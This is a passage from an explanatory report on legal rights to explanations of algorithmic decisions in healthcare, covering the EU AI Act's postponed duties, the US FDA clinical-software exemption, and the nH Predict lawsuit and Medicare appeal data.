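French law goes further when a public body uses an algorithm to help make a decision about someone. That person can ask what part the algorithm played, which data it used, where the data came from, and how it weighted the factors in their case. The right applies even when an official made the final decision.

### The AI Act and its delayed duties

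The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Other articles require logs, which the organisation using the system must keep for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a hospital deleted its logs after six months, it could not use them to check predictions about which patients would die within a year.

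Articles 13 and 14 mainly help organisations and regulators examine a system. Article 86 lets an affected person demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision seriously affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part.

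Article 86 does not cover every high-risk system. The list includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems for emergency triage, and systems that assess risk for health insurance. Ruth could use Article 86 if she applied to a public hospital whose programme counted as such a service, but it would not apply to a patient whose scan was misread by software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

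Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as eligibility for healthcare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The postponed duties include those in Articles 13 and 14.

Article 86 appears not to have been postponed with them. It is in a later chapter of the Act, on enforcement and remedies, for which the general starting date was 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. An organisation could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027. A patient could reply that the list of high-risk uses is already in the Act, and a court may have to decide between them. Even if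 the patient is right, the organisation may struggle to explain a decision properly while its supplier has no duty under Article 13 to help it interpret the system's output.

### Clinical software in the United States

American law uses the possibility of review to decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under a statute of 2016, software is exempt from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions:

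1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

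A score like Epic's End-of-Life Index might meet the fourth condition if doctors could see its 46 features and their weights. Stanford's 2017 network probably would not, since nobody could review the basis for a score of 0.946. Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, no matter how good its explanations are.

The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It still expects developers to give professionals a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and the results of validation. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that makes only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

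Clinicians in experiments have often followed wrong advice even when an explanation exposed the fault, so the exemption's premise that professionals can check advice if they can see its basis is doubtful. Under the statute, the exemption depends on what the developer intends, so a company need not show that doctors catch more errors with its explanations. If the software qualifies, the FDA does not examine whether it works before doctors use it. The law therefore substitutes the review of single recommendations for a review of the whole system, although one doctor who sees a few patients a week is unlikely to notice that a tool fails more often for women.

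Since January 2025, a separate federal rule on electronic health records has required companies with federally certified record software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the training data, how the developer tested it for fairness, and how well it performed on outside data. A hospital can learn from this information that nobody has tested a tool on patients like its own, but the rule does not require the tool to perform well.

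In December 2025, the federal office responsible for this rule proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider reduction in regulation. Without them, a hospital would have to negotiate for the same information in its contract. Large hospitals might get it, but a small clinic with no statisticians and little bargaining power probably would not.

### The dispute over nH Predict

The lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, shows what people can obtain when they sue. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces the lawsuit to the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further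 care, until he died.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a new patient with about six million others in a database to predict how many days of care the new patient will need. In November 2023, Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued on behalf of people with Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide public health cover for older Americans. They claim that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

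The court narrowed the case before examining any evidence about the program. *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reported in February that the plaintiffs could proceed with claims for breach of contract. Federal law ruled out several of their other claims. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The plaintiffs could therefore win even if UnitedHealth proved that nH Predict is accurate.

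UnitedHealth also asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused, so the plaintiffs could seek evidence about the treatment of everyone they hope to represent. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota then decided what UnitedHealth had to hand over in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

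| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| The program | How it works, its goals, expected benefits and use, and who developed it | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Policies | Rules and training for claims at skilled nursing facilities since 2017, and analyses of nH Predict | Documents about compliance with general medical standards, and policies for facilities that do not use the program |
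| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital, and the purchase of naviHealth for that purpose | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI and claims for care after hospital | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth staff |
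| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names | None |

The judge denied the plaintiffs the source code and medical guidelines because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the claim of a broken promise about who decides. She did not rule that they were trade secrets. Her decision is consistent with the remaining claims, but without the program's rules and guidelines, the plaintiffs will find it hard to show why the program predicted the number of days it did for Lokken, or whether the prediction was medically reasonable.

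Regulators and courts can still find out whether doctors had any real power to disagree with the program. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the program's predictions, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For patients with an average predicted stay of 20 days, that would allow a difference of about five hours. If confirmed, this would be stronger evidence that the program was making the decisions than an explanation of any single prediction would be. It would come from the kinds of records Cobbe and colleagues recommend, which cover why an organisation commissioned a system and how staff used it.

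The judge also cited an October 2024 US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it does not isolate the software's effect, because UnitedHealth introduced naviHealth and the software together. Records of policies and staff incentives from before and after 2019 could help separate the two effects, and the judge gave the plaintiffs access to records from before the change for a similar reason.

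A doctor's signature does not prove that the doctor made the decision. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a separate case against the insurer Cigna, in which the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court in October to let them represent 3 million people. If the allegation is true, a reviewer would learn more about the doctors' part in those refusals from the logged times than from any reasons the doctors signed.

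No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors. In May 2026, UnitedHealth got more time to produce the documents the judge had ordered. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a new defence, the filed rate doctrine, which bars some lawsuits that would in effect challenge prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent the whole group. Under that order, the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after the plaintiffs sued and more than five after Lokken's insurer stopped paying.

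### Explanations, justifications and reversals

These laws ask for different things and give them to different people.

| Law | What it requires | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation and the person's data | The person affected |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | The person affected |
| US credit rules | The main reasons for a refusal | The applicant |
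| US exemption for clinical software | A reviewable basis for each recommendation | The health professional |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions and performance figures | The organisation using the system |
| US rule on health-record software | Records of design and testing | Users of the software |
| English administrative law | A proper process | The court |

The US credit rules require more than the agency told CK. A lender that refuses an application has to give specific reasons, and it cannot just report that the applicant's score was too low. But the lender can satisfy the rule by giving an accurate reason, such as high credit card balances, without justifying the weight it gave them. The explanations required by the GDPR and Article 86 may also help a person argue that a decision was unjustified, but the duty to explain does not itself oblige anyone to justify the decision.

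Medicare's rules come closer to requiring a justification. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told private insurers that they could use software to predict how long a patient would need care after leaving the hospital, but could not end the care based on that prediction alone. To end it, they had to reassess the patient and show that she no longer met the conditions for that care. An insurer that ended care without reassessing the patient would break this rule even if it fully explained the prediction.

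The clearest evidence of reversals also comes from Medicare. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those they appealed, including 97 percent of those naviHealth had issued.

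The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case similarly claim that about 90 percent of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. People online call this a "90 percent error rate" for the program, but HEALTH CARE un-covered points out that it covers only the refusals patients challenged. Those patients may have had the strongest cases. The inspector general's figures concern admission to a facility, whereas Lokken's dispute was about how long he could stay. They also do not show whether nH Predict played any part in the refusals.

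They also do not show that explanations led to the reversals. An appeal prompts someone to reconsider the patient's needs, perhaps with new documents from her doctor, and this can expose a wrong refusal whether software or a person made it. Appeals succeed less often for some other kinds of care. ASHE, an association for people who run hospital buildings, reports that insurers reversed 43 percent of challenged refusals of inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent of those for long-term care hospitals. The much higher figure for nursing facilities suggests that the first reviews there were unusually poor.

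Of every 1,000 refusals in the inspector general's study, patients appealed 180 and won 171. If a quarter of the other 820 were also wrong, 205 people would have gone without care they were entitled to, more than the number who got it by appealing. Better explanations might lead more people to appeal, though a simple form and help filling it in might have a larger effect.

Insurers reversed nearly all of naviHealth's refusals when people appealed. The investigators could discover this because they had data on individual requests that identified the contractor, but none of those patients could have discovered it from her own file. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommends that Medicare's managers collect such data regularly, find out why refusal rates vary so much between insurers and contractors, and deal with the failures in first reviews. Medicare's managers did not explicitly agree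 or disagree with the last two recommendations.
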